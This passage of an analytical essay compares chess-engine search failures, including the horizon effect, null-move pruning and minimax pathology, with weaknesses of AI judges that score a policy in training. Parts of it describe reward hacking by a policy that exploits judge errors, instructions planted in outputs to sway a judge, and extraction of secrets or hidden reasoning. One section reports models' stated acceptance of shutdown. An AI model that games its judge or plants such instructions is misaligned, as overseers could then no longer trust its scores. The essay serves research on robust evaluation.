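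Like the chess program, a policy trained on a judge's scores maximises the sum of true quality and the judge's error. The chess program's maximising harms its own play, whereas in training the policy maximises and the judge has the limited horizon. If a judge checks only the first ten steps of a solution, solutions whose mistakes come at step eleven will tend to score higher, so training will favour them.

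### Repairs to the horizon

Programmers had several remedies for the horizon effect, and each one worked on a particular kind of delay.

Quiescence search is the extra search through captures that the program in the trapped-bishop example ran after its third ply. It largely prevents mistakes like that of the one-ply search that lost its queen for a guarded knight. It also lets either side decline to capture, since otherwise the program would have to score forced bad trades, as UC Irvine's lecture notes *Which nodes to search?* (1997) explain. But it misses threats that begin with a move that isn't a capture, such as Black's pawn advance. Marsland lists forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and threats of checkmate among the things quiescence search handled badly in 1991. He gives a position in which Black is about to lose its queen to a bishop on a long diagonal and can block the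 diagonal with four pawns in turn, each of which the bishop takes. Even an eight-ply search may end with four pawns lost and the queen apparently safe.

Richard Greenblatt devised an early remedy for such threats. His program checked each new best line by searching it two plies further. In the trapped-bishop position, this check shows that the threat remains. Berliner objected that the check works only against threats that take one move to carry out, and concluded that shifting the horizon was not enough.

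Check and recapture extensions compensate for the search depth that delaying moves use up. A check and its reply take two plies, so a program searching eight plies has six left after one check and four after two. With enough checks, it can push the loss of its queen past the end of the search. Hyatt's program searches one ply deeper for every check, and a similar rule stops a capture and recapture from using two whole plies. Muller (2006) describes another version, in which each side has its own allotment of plies and a player who stalls with exchanges uses up only their own. None of these rules covers every delay. In Berliner's example, the pawn push 1.e5 is neither a check nor a capture, and the reply is not a recapture.

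Singular extensions deepen the search wherever one move scores much better than every alternative, rather than relying on a list of move types. The assumption is that play there is nearly forced. To find such moves, the program first runs a shallower search to test whether every alternative falls short by some margin. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced the method in ChipTest, the 1987 North American computer champion, and argued that it contributed more to the program's success than raw speed did. A programmer quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* said that a version that needs less computation was apparently the main reason for Stockfish 1.6's large gain in strength in 2009. However, the rule relies on the scores the search already has. If two replies score about equally well, the program extends neither, even if the higher-scoring one fails two plies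 later.

Muller's *Horizon effect* (2022) proposes a further fix for chess programs with deliberately limited depth, which still make small sacrifices to push a known bad outcome beyond the depth they search. The program would list moves whose scores collapsed under deeper search, and reuse the bad score whenever the same move came up again with too little depth left to test it. Muller points out that this replaces the old error with a new one, because a preparatory move sometimes does make a listed move safe. He expects the new error to be rarer, which seems likely, but he had not tested this.

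Berliner wanted to drop the fixed depth limit and continue each line until every term in the evaluation function had settled. His own program, CAPS-II, regularly looked ten plies ahead but did not play well. He also predicted that programs of the usual kind would never reach master strength, because searching two plies deeper took about twenty times as long. Belle, which relied on special hardware to search deeply, earned a US master rating in 1983. Berliner was therefore wrong about how strong such programs could become, but this does not refute his account of their errors, because a program can reach master strength and still have exploitable errors at its horizon.

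### Errors inside the stated depth

Much of the later gain in depth came from forward pruning, which skips lines that look unpromising. Unlike alpha-beta search, forward pruning can skip a line that would have changed the result. A program that reports a ten-ply search may have searched many lines to six plies or fewer, so errors can occur well before the tenth ply.

Null-move pruning is the best-known example. It assumes that making the best move is always at least as good as making no move. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2002) explains that, at each position, the program lets the side to move skip its turn and then searches what follows to a reduced depth. If that side still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program abandons the line. With eight plies left and a reduction of two, the search after the skipped turn covers five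 plies instead of seven. The program therefore misses a threat that takes six or seven plies to appear, and may wrongly treat the side that skipped its turn as safe.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured how often this happens. They searched 434 positions with a forced checkmate in four moves (seven plies) to a depth of eight plies, and 353 positions with a mate in five (nine plies) to a depth of ten. Every mate was within the stated depth.

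| Depth reduction after the pass | Mates in four found, of 434 | Mates in five found, of 353 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 433 | 347 |
| 2 plies | 385 | 292 |
| 3 plies | 379 | 286 |
| 3 plies, with verification | 431 | 340 |

At the usual reduction of two plies, the program missed 11% of the shorter mates and 17% of the longer ones. Programmers accepted this because pruning saved so much work. In a separate test at ten plies, a reduction of two required searching about a sixth as many positions as a reduction of one. Programs with forward pruning had won every world computer championship since 1992. The faster search made them stronger on average but added errors that a full search to the same depth would avoid.

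The pruning rule also fails in zugzwang, a position in which a player would be better off passing but has to move. Suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on d7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has only a king on d8. If it is Black's turn, the king must move to c7, and White's king then moves to e7 and ensures that the pawn becomes a queen. If Black could pass, White would have to abandon the pawn or leave Black with no legal move, and either is a draw. A null-move search therefore scores this lost position as at least a draw for Black. The program can repeat the error at any depth, because the pruning rule assumes that passing is never better than moving, and here it is.

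Programs usually turn off null moves in endings with only kings and pawns, where zugzwang is common. That removes most of the problem, but the Chessprogramming wiki's *Null Move Test-Positions* includes a case where each side has a queen and a rook.

Verification is a better repair. When the search after a pass suggests abandoning a line, the program continues with the real moves at one ply less. If all of them score worse than passing did, it has found a zugzwang and searches again at full depth. This version beat the usual one 68.5 to 31.5 over 100 games. It still missed 3 of the shorter mates and 13 of the longer ones, partly because the program still uses ordinary null-move pruning further down each line it is verifying.

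### How depth made delaying moves too expensive

The main reply to this view is that delaying moves give up material, and pushing a loss beyond the reach of a deeper search takes more of them. By 1995 McCracken had noticed that it was hard to construct a sensible position that would make a search of eight to ten plies miss a loss in this way, because the material given up to hide the loss would be worth more than the loss itself.

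Suppose a search needs at least D plies to detect a loss of size L, and each delay gives up material worth δ and uses two plies. After k delays, a program searching d plies misses the loss if D + 2k > d, and it prefers the delays only if kδ < L. If the loss is a bishop worth 320 and each delay gives up a pawn worth 100, the program will give up at most three pawns. Any search of D + 6 plies or more will therefore detect the loss of the bishop despite the delays, and the program will stop giving up pawns.

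In practice the effect did become rare. In 1983, many programs gave up four pawns to a bishop, one after another, to save a rook they did not need, and turned a won game into a draw. When Friedel tried to recreate this in 2020, the program on his web page won the position easily even with a thousandth of a second per move. Hyatt wrote in 2006 that the effect was still there but much less obvious, partly because of better extensions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*, Amir Ban, another chess programmer, had argued in 1998 that searching deeper was a poor way to limit the damage. Programs gained depth and extensions over the same years, so we can't tell from this record how much each contributed.

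The argument also assumes that each delaying move loses something (δ > 0). If δ is zero, a program can keep making delaying moves until it runs out of them. McCracken suggested that a player might chase a valuable enemy piece around the board for a few moves while a slow attack went unnoticed, though he had trouble constructing an example.

Delays that give up little material can be easier to find on larger boards, where there are more pieces to threaten and more places to make a small sacrifice. *Horizon effect*, by Bicknell, Nordlandia and Muller, discusses a 2017 search log in which Muller's program for a larger-board game favoured one move up to five plies. At six plies it found the refutation, and the move's score fell from −9.0 to −18.4. The program then put a pointless sacrifice before the same move, which pushed the refutation beyond the search depth and raised the score to −12.4.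 At nine plies it found the refutation again, after the sacrifice, and the score fell to −23.4. The program took about 70 minutes of searching to settle on a reasonable move.

### Rare in play and rare under attack

Ordinary games are a poor guide to how many horizon errors an attacker could find, partly because people mostly notice the errors that lead to a worse result. Friedel's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* describes a 1983 chess computer that, after an hour and a half, found the correct first move of a famous puzzle, a knight sacrifice. It seemed to have calculated a checkmate eleven plies away. A reader moved some of the pieces so that the solution no longer worked, and showed that the computer had only been delaying the promotion of an enemy pawn. After a full night of searching, it switched to a losing move.

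An attacker can also steer the game towards positions that cause horizon errors. Sheppard said in 1995 that these errors occurred especially against human players strong enough to do this, and Friedel had done it on purpose in 1983. In his position, Black has a knight stuck in the corner next to White's king, and pawns that will win the game. If White takes the knight, White loses, because Black's king comes forward to support the pawns. Friedel, playing White, moved his king one square away instead. The computer calculated that if its own king came forward, White could go back and win the knight, so it gave up a pawn to delay losing the knight. White took the pawn with a bishop and moved the bishop out of the Black king's reach. The computer gave up a second pawn to save the knight again, and the game was a draw.

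Friedel explains that the trick would have failed if his king had stayed next to the knight. The computer would have calculated that the knight was lost whatever it played, so it would have ignored the knight and won. By moving his king away, he made the loss distant enough for one sacrificed pawn to hide it. In the notation above, he increased D until it was close to d.

By the same arithmetic, with a bishop at stake and pawns as the delays, a program can be fooled when D lies between d − 5 and d. This band is six plies wide whether the program searches ten plies or thirty, so extra depth moves it without narrowing it. In that sense, Berliner was right about shifting the horizon. However, an attacker facing a thirty-ply search needs a loss that is certain but takes at least twenty-five plies to show, and such losses may be rare in chess. Extra depth could still remove most of the exploits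 if slow losses are much rarer than quick ones or much harder to set up.

ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon*, Friedel's later retelling, says that tricking today's programs this way is "almost impossible". Friedel was one of the people who used to do it, so his opinion deserves some weight. But it is based on what people can construct by hand, and an adversary that trains against a program can try vastly more positions.

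## The view that deeper search can make judgments worse

In some games, a program that looks further ahead chooses worse moves. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved this for an infinite family of simple games. In these games, deeper search brings the program's choice closer to random unless the search reaches the end of the game. Don Beal discovered the effect independently at about the same time, and researchers now call it game-tree pathology. Unlike the horizon effect, which leaves errors where the search stops, pathology occurs when the search itself creates errors that the evaluation function alone would not have made. If judges had the same fault, the exploitation gap could grow as they used more compute.

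Pathology is consistent with the limit on minimax errors described earlier. Under that limit, a search is never wrong by more than the evaluation function's largest error. Pathology makes errors more frequent, while the limit applies only to their size. In a game without draws, an evaluation function that rates a lost position as won has already made the largest possible error, so the limit rules nothing out.

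### How search multiplies errors

Suppose a game gives the player two moves in every position, and each position is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost otherwise. Suppose also that the evaluation function misjudges each position 10% of the time, independently of the others. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) calculates how a one-ply search changes this error rate.

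| Winning moves in the position | How the search misjudges it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes at least one losing move for a winning one | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| One | Misses the winning move and is right about the losing one | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Two | Misses both | 0.1² = 0.01 |

Search makes the program more accurate in won positions but nearly doubles its error rate in lost ones. In a lost position, misjudging a single move is enough to make the program rate the position as won, so each extra move it evaluates makes that error more likely. With ten losing moves instead of two, it would rate a lost position as won 65% of the time.

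A judge would have this problem if it accepted an answer whenever any of several lines of reasoning supported it. If it instead rejected an answer whenever any of them found a fault, adding lines of reasoning would produce more false rejections and fewer false acceptances.

Whether search helps on average depends on how common lost positions are. Let p be the share of positions that are lost at one level of the tree. A position one ply higher is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, which happens with probability (1 − p)². The share stays the same from level to level if

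p = (1 − p)²,

which gives p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Then 38.2% of positions have no winning move, 47.2% have one and 14.6% have two. The average error after one ply is

0.382 × 0.19 + 0.472 × 0.09 + 0.146 × 0.01 ≈ 0.117.

So one ply of search has raised the error rate from 10% to 11.7%.

We can't find the error after two plies by putting 11.7% back into the same sum, because lost and won positions no longer have the same error rate. It is now 19% for lost positions and 7.1% for won ones. Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, therefore tracks two rates. Let f be the share of lost positions that the program rates as won (false wins), and g the share of won positions that it rates as lost (false losses). One ply higher, they become

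f′ = 1 − (1 − g)²

g′ = [2p(1 − p) · f(1 − g) + p² · f²] / (1 − p).

The first equation holds because both moves from a lost position lead to positions the opponent can win, and one false loss between them produces a false win. In the second, a false loss requires the program to miss every winning move without mistaking a losing move for a winning one. Dividing by 1 − p turns the result into a share of won positions.

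The rates also determine how often the program picks the wrong move when one move wins and the other loses. It always does if it misjudges both resulting positions. If it misjudges only one, both positions get the same rating and it has to guess. The total probability of picking the wrong move is therefore (f + g)/2.

| Plies searched below each position | False wins (f) | False losses (g) | All positions misjudged | Wrong move chosen |
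|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 36.1% | 11.7% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| 9 | 59.9% | 13.6% | 31.2% | 36.7% |

As the search gets deeper, the chance of choosing the wrong move approaches 50%. Nau explains that the program becomes increasingly likely to give all its moves the same value, so it has to choose at random.

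Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game must have some positions where deeper search makes judgments worse, because a game that either side can win must contain lost positions. But a lost position doesn't always have this effect. If the opponent has two winning replies to each of the program's moves, a two-ply search cuts the error there from 10% to about 2%, because the program would have to misjudge both winning replies to the same move.

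### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess programs gain from extra depth, as the matches with Belle and Fritz showed, and Nau acknowledged in 1980 that chess and checkers seemed to be exceptions. The example above differs from chess in at least three ways. Its errors are independent, its evaluations have only two values, and no position in the middle of the game is easier to judge than any other.

In chess, one move rarely changes everything, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. Luštrek checked this with the chess program Crafty on 450,000 positions and found that evaluations after a move clustered around the evaluation before it. A clearly lost position therefore mostly leads to other clearly lost positions, and the program is unlikely to misjudge one of them as a win.

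Errors can also be similar in neighbouring positions, which makes them less harmful. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko of the chess ending with king and rook against king, in which deeper search could make the evaluations less accurate but improve the choice of moves. The evaluations at the end of the search were all off by about the same amount, so their order stayed correct. Training with GRPO is similar, because a policy gains nothing if the judge overrates every output in a group equally, but does gain from an exploit that only one output contains.

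Fine-grained evaluations help too. Luštrek's 2004 model gives each position a real number close to the value of the position before it, and adds random noise where the search stops. With either two or five moves per position, deeper search led to fewer wrong moves. The pathology came back only when the model confined the values to a range too narrow for them to spread out properly. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek 2008) explains that more positions are clearly won or lost further down the tree, and noise of a fixed size rarely turns one into the other. The evaluation function therefore makes fewer win-or-loss errors at greater depth, which can outweigh the errors that minimax adds. Judges that only accept or reject an answer don't have this protection, because any error reverses the verdict.

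Judea Pearl proposed that traps, his term for decisive positions that occur early in a game, also help protect chess programs from pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions. He calculated that better evaluation alone would prevent pathology only if the evaluation function became more than 50% more accurate with each ply (one player's move), and few improve that much. But deeper search also finds more checkmates and other positions whose value is certain, which offset errors in the estimates elsewhere. A judge gets similar help from any check that settles the matter, such as running a program and seeing it crash.

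Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a paper first presented in 1985, tested Pearl's idea on a game that Pearl had invented. Two players take turns cutting a board of randomly placed ones and zeros, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding all but one piece. The last square decides who wins. Counting the ones on a board predicts the winner fairly accurately, but programs that rely on this count can play worse when they look further ahead. Abramson's only change was to score a board as a certain win or loss if it contained a decisive pattern, such as a complete row of ones. In 100 random games for each setting, looking further ahead no longer made the program play worse in any of the cases where it had before.

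Evidence from kalah, a game of capturing seeds from pits, conflicts with Pearl's explanation. *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching* (Chi and Nau, 2013), also from the 1980s, compared minimax with the product rule, which treats evaluations as independent probabilities of winning and multiplies them. The product rule did significantly better at four of the six depths tested, and minimax at only one. When the rules were changed so that a game no longer ended early if a player ran out of moves, minimax did better at five depths, although Pearl's explanation suggests the change should have hurt it. This evidence is indirect because the paper compares two rules at the same depth and doesn't test whether either gets worse with more depth.

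In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) used simulated games and three real ones to try to determine which factors matter most in making deeper search harmful. Deeper search was most likely to worsen decisions when positions offered many moves, evaluations had few possible values and neighbouring positions had unrelated true values. In the chess endings they studied, it helped overall but led to worse decisions in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. In a modified version of kalah with enough moves per position, it made decisions worse throughout the game. It also led to worse decisions in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent.

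A program that reaches those chess positions by chance loses little from them. An opponent who could steer the game towards them would gain more, as Friedel did when he steered the 1983 computer into horizon errors. A policy similarly chooses which outputs its judge scores. But in chess endings an opponent would need to know where the bad positions are, and none of these experiments trained an opponent to find them.

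### Changing how the program combines values

Since minimax is part of the problem, passing values up the tree differently may help. In *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013, originally 1985) tested a compromise rule, halfway between minimax and the product rule, on random board-splitting games. They played each board twice, swapping the players' places, and counted only the boards on which one method won both games. At a depth of eight plies, the compromise rule won 77% of these boards against minimax. In a version of the game where neighbouring positions had similar values, the differences between the rules were much smaller.

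Zuckerman and colleagues keep minimax but let the program ignore a search that has made its estimate less reliable. Their program tracks the probability of error along with each value. Suppose an evaluation function with a 10% error rate and a one-ply search both rate a position as lost. If the search has a 19% chance of being wrong, the program keeps the 10% error estimate. In their two-ply example, this lowers the estimated error at the top of the tree from 17.3% to 9.1%.

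On board-splitting games with an evaluation function that was wrong 20% of the time, this method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax when searching seven plies deep. It also won more games of kalah at every depth tested. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and Zuckerman and colleagues point out that an evaluation function that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge those that follow from it. Any judge that counts several lines of reasoning as separate evidence has the same weakness, because they may share a mistake, much as the three judges in Zhou's experiment often accepted the same wrong answers.

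### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations it collects, so it does not amplify errors in the same way as minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that it can still get worse with more search. They tested UCT, the most widely used version, which at each step picks the move with the highest value of

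Q̄ + c · √(log N / n).

Here Q̄ is the average evaluation of the move so far, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Unlike AlphaZero's formula, this one has no term for the prior probability that a neural network assigns to the move.

Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of games to test this view. When the player to move is in a winning position, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0 every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does.

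At γ = 1, more search can make judgments worse even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. Suppose each position has two moves, and the program compares its winning move with its losing one by averaging over all the positions that could follow at a given depth. The share of positions won for the program is 100% immediately after the winning move and 0% immediately after the losing one. Three plies later the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and seven plies later they are 67.2% and 66.4%. The difference halves with each ply because most of the positions in the average come from blunders that no good player would make. If the search spreads evenly over the tree, most of the positions it averages are deep ones, so the two moves look almost equally good.

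Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens at γ = 1 if c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is now the total search budget. With a budget of 1,000 positions, c would have to be about 8,500, which is extreme because the evaluations only run from 0 to 1. In their experiments, however, the problem often appeared at far lower values of c. For each setting they generated 500 games, each 50 plies long, and gave the search between 10 and 100,000 positions. They drew the evaluations from distributions of Stockfish's evaluations of won and lost chess positions. At γ = 1, more search made decisions worse whatever the other settings. At γ = 0.9, it did so mainly when there were many moves per position and the search explored widely, and at γ = 0.5 the effect almost disappeared.

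Even with fine-grained evaluations, ordinary alpha-beta search also got worse with depth in these games, especially when γ was at least 0.7. UCT showed little sign of this pathology on the older board-splitting games, so a game can be pathological for minimax but not for Monte Carlo tree search.

Chess has many positions of the risky kind. Using deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the truth, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled. But they did not run UCT on real games, where programs use a network to steer the search away from obvious blunders. Leela and Alsakka's small network both improved with more search. The 2022 result is therefore a warning that averaging can make deeper search less accurate, but it is not evidence that strong chess or Go programs have this problem. A judge that simulates the consequences of an answer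 should simulate people who act sensibly. If they act at random, the judge may learn very little about the answer from the average.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Language models can also do worse when they reason for longer. In July 2025, Gema, Hägele and colleagues reported in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* a set of tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek, first using prompts that specified how much to reason. They also had each model answer every question five times with no length specified, and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones.

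| Task | Prompt sets the amount of reasoning | Model chooses the length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant statistics in the question | Claude Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to 85–90%; OpenAI's o3 is stable | Opus 4 falls similarly; DeepSeek R1 falls from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant computer code in the question | Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improves | Opus 4 falls by less; R1 is stable |
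| Predicting a student's grade from daily habits, without examples | Opus 4 and R1 get worse | Mostly flat or noisy |
| Logic puzzles with many interlocking clues | Opus 4 improves, worsens and then recovers; R1 gets worse | Opus 4, o3 and R1 all get worse |

The counting questions were trivial. In a typical one, models had to count the fruits after reading about an apple, an orange and some probabilities. In their written reasoning, they often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions and tried to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's models resisted distractions better but had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution. With more distractions, o3 did better, apparently because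 the puzzle became harder to recognise.

In the shortest answers to the logic puzzles, the model worked through the clues in order. In the longest, it tried one hypothesis after another and second-guessed deductions it had already made.

The grading task comes closest to what a judge does, because the model has to predict a score from features that are not all relevant. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the true grades, at 0.73. With little reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours, but as it reasoned for longer it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades poorly. Showing it other students with their actual grades largely fixed this. A developer could give a judge examples of scored answers, though these would help less against an exploit unlike any of the examples.

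Gema and colleagues also asked models about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot, while o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. These answers are stated preferences, so they are not evidence of how accurately the models would judge someone else's work.

The results where models chose how long to reason are hard to interpret because a model may write more after making an early mistake, in which case the mistake causes the length rather than the reverse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) mentions this explanation for an earlier finding that longer answers were less accurate. The results where the prompt set the amount of reasoning avoid most of this problem, and they showed smaller and less consistent declines. Gema and colleagues also designed most of the tasks to bring out these declines. On standard arithmetic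 tests, the models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer, even on one that adds irrelevant sentences to school problems.

None of the tasks involved a model judging another model's output either. Even if longer reasoning made a judge less accurate, exploitation would increase only if the new errors favoured some kind of output that the policy could learn to produce. For example, a policy might learn to add irrelevant but technical-looking detail that distracts a long-reasoning judge from a mistake it would have caught with less reasoning. But the same detail could just as well make the judge reject good answers, which would teach the policy to leave it out.

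Later work has mostly confirmed that extra reasoning can make answers worse, and has specified some of the conditions under which it does. *Thinking Long, but Short* reports that accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning, then becomes unstable and falls as the model starts to repeat itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to choose between them. Otherwise, it may only amplify errors. The need for a reliable way to choose is a problem for judges, because developers use them when they lack a reliable way to check answers.

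*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) raises a problem with generating many candidates and keeping the one that an imperfect scorer rates highest. As the number of candidates grows, so does the chance that the scorer has overrated the winner. A judge that uses its extra compute to write many critiques and acts on the most convincing one may likewise select for persuasive critiques over correct ones.

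On the other side, *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems and found that performance rose steadily with compute when each type of model used its best strategy, though no single strategy was best everywhere. This is consistent with the failures above, because a larger budget need not hurt a developer who knows when to stop a model. But finding the best strategy requires problems with known answers, and a strategy that works on those may not be the best one against a policy that adapts to the judge.

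### Resisting instructions hidden in the text

A policy can also try to influence its judge directly, by writing instructions into the output that the judge reads. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning helps OpenAI's models resist such attacks. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (July 2025) repeated the test in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* on twelve open models, with reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer at once when it reached its budget, and added the word "Wait" to keep it going if it tried to stop early.

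They measured resistance separately for the final answer and the reasoning. In the reasoning measure, they counted any unsafe content as a failure, regardless of the model's final answer.

| Attack | Resistance in the final answer | Resistance in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a document | QwQ-32B rises from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B falls from about 90% to below 20% |
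| Attempts to extract a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B rises from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B falls by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stays at about 70% | Models fall by 20% to 40% |

The reversal follows largely from how the second measure works. If each token has at least a small probability q of being unsafe, the chance that unsafe content appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

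1 − (1 − q)^L.

If q is one in ten thousand, the probability is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. A longer text can only add to the count, even if the model later rejects the unsafe idea, as a careful reasoner often would.

The rise from 35% to 75% is the most important result for a judge's verdict, because a policy earns reward only through the final score. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning failures are of less practical concern for planted instructions, since those attackers mainly want to change the final output. They also note that their prompts told the models to ignore other instructions in the document, and that longer reasoning helped mainly by giving the models room to recognise and apply this rule. A judge would need a similar rule, and it would not help against an answer that is wrong and persuasive but contains no planted instructions.

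The reasoning matters more if the policy can see it. Some developers may want to give a policy the judge's written critique along with the score, and a longer critique is more likely to reveal a secret, such as a hidden answer key. Keeping the reasoning private reduces this risk but may not remove it. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues cite, people got each of two OpenAI models to reveal its hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

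Judges that use tools while they reason face a further risk, because a tool call takes effect before the verdict and hiding the reasoning does not undo it. When Wu and colleagues let models write tool calls into their reasoning, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The tools were simulated, so the figures may differ for a judge that can run code. A planted instruction that made such a judge skip a test or alter a file could also change the score.

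## Chess errors that extra depth does not fix

Some errors in chess programs disappear once the search goes deep enough. *Chess AI* (2021) describes Stockfish 14's analysis of Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed position that White wins with a long combination. Stockfish first evaluated Black as 2.84 pawns ahead and favored White only at greater depth. In a corrected version, where White forces checkmate in 30 plies, Stockfish needed a nominal depth of 37 rather than 30 because it searches unpromising moves less deeply.

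Errors in evaluating a fortress are harder to fix. A fortress is a position in which one side has more material but cannot make progress against correct defence, often because the pawns are locked and the extra pieces have no way through. Suppose the evaluation function rates every position inside the fortress v because of the extra material, and neither side can do better by leaving. Every line that stays inside then ends in v, so minimax returns v whether the search covers two plies or forty. The true value is zero, a draw, so the error is v at every depth.

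A player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move. After n such plies, a search must reach 100 − n plies ahead to find the draw, so a program that searches 20 plies ahead finds it only after 80 have been played. The program may then respond badly, as Rybka did in two games described below.

### The Penrose positions

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a chess fortress as a test of how human and computer thinking differ. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, which puts Black almost 30 pawns ahead by Klein's piece values. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. Any other move loses, including taking a rook with a pawn, which opens the position.

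In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) made variants of this position by adding and removing pieces, and recorded how a web version of Stockfish, not running at full strength, evaluated them. All the variants in this table are draws.

| Change to the Penrose position | Stockfish's verdict |
|---|---|
| One black bishop instead of three | Right |
| Two black bishops | Wrong |
| One black bishop and three extra black pawns | Right |
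| One black bishop and four extra black pawns | Wrong |
| A third black rook instead of the queen | Wrong, Black is winning |
| A third black rook instead of the queen, and one black bishop | Right |
| No black queen, and nine white bishops on light squares | Wrong, White is winning |

The size of the material advantage can't fully explain Stockfish's errors. Stockfish evaluated the version with three extra pawns correctly but not the one with a second bishop, although a bishop is worth about three pawns. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that Stockfish misjudges positions once the advantage passes some threshold, but free bishops also give the search many more lines to follow, all of them pointless.

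One mistake in the collection was an ordinary one that a deeper search would have avoided. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for Black until White had played the first of them.

To measure how much search helps, Zahavy and colleagues had several programs evaluate 53 positions, all Penrose variants, other fortresses or similar locked positions. They also used 200 difficult puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts collected. AlphaZero examined a million positions at the shorter setting and 100 million at the longer one, and the other programs had 2 or 20 minutes. The varied team is ten AlphaZero players that share one network. In training, nine of them earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the others.

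| Program | Fortress set, short | Fortress set, long | Hard puzzles, short | Hard puzzles, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% | 56.7% | 73.9% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% | 79.6% | 87.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% | 32.4% | 66.0% |
| Varied team, program picks the player | 41.5% | 49.7% | 60.2% | 77.6% |
| Varied team, any player right | 43.4% | 54.7% | 69.0% | 84.2% |

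With a hundred times as much search, AlphaZero solved twice as many of the hard puzzles but only slightly more of the fortress set. Stockfish 8 showed the same contrast. But Stockfish 15 gained 14 percentage points on the fortress set when given ten times as long, so a fair number of its errors there depended on depth. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses and less aggressive pruning, did almost as well in 2 minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20.

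The varied team helped less than the last row suggests, because that row counts a position as solved if any of the ten players got it right. When the program had to choose which player to follow, it scored 49.7% on the fortress set at the longer setting, slightly below the 50.3% one player scored alone. A developer with a panel of varied judges would likewise need to know which judge to rely on.

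Of the 53 positions, 46 are draws. A rule that always answered "draw" would score 87%, far better than any of these programs. Most of their errors must therefore have been draws misclassified as wins or losses. A policy can exploit errors that consistently go in one direction far more easily than random ones.

The network can learn to recognise fortresses. In a separate experiment, an AlphaZero with a smaller training budget solved under 4% of the fortress set. Zahavy and colleagues then started half of its practice games from the test positions, without giving it the solutions, after which it solved 96%. Ordinary self-play had presumably never produced such positions.

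It generalized poorly to new positions. When it trained on 36 of the positions and was tested on the Penrose position and its variants, none of which it had seen, it solved 2 out of 17. When the split was random, so that the training set included variants of the test positions, it solved 15 out of 17. Even that is weak evidence of understanding, because always answering "draw" would have done about as well. A judge trained on one known exploit may likewise fall for others based on the same misjudgment.

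### Detecting a fortress from a flat evaluation

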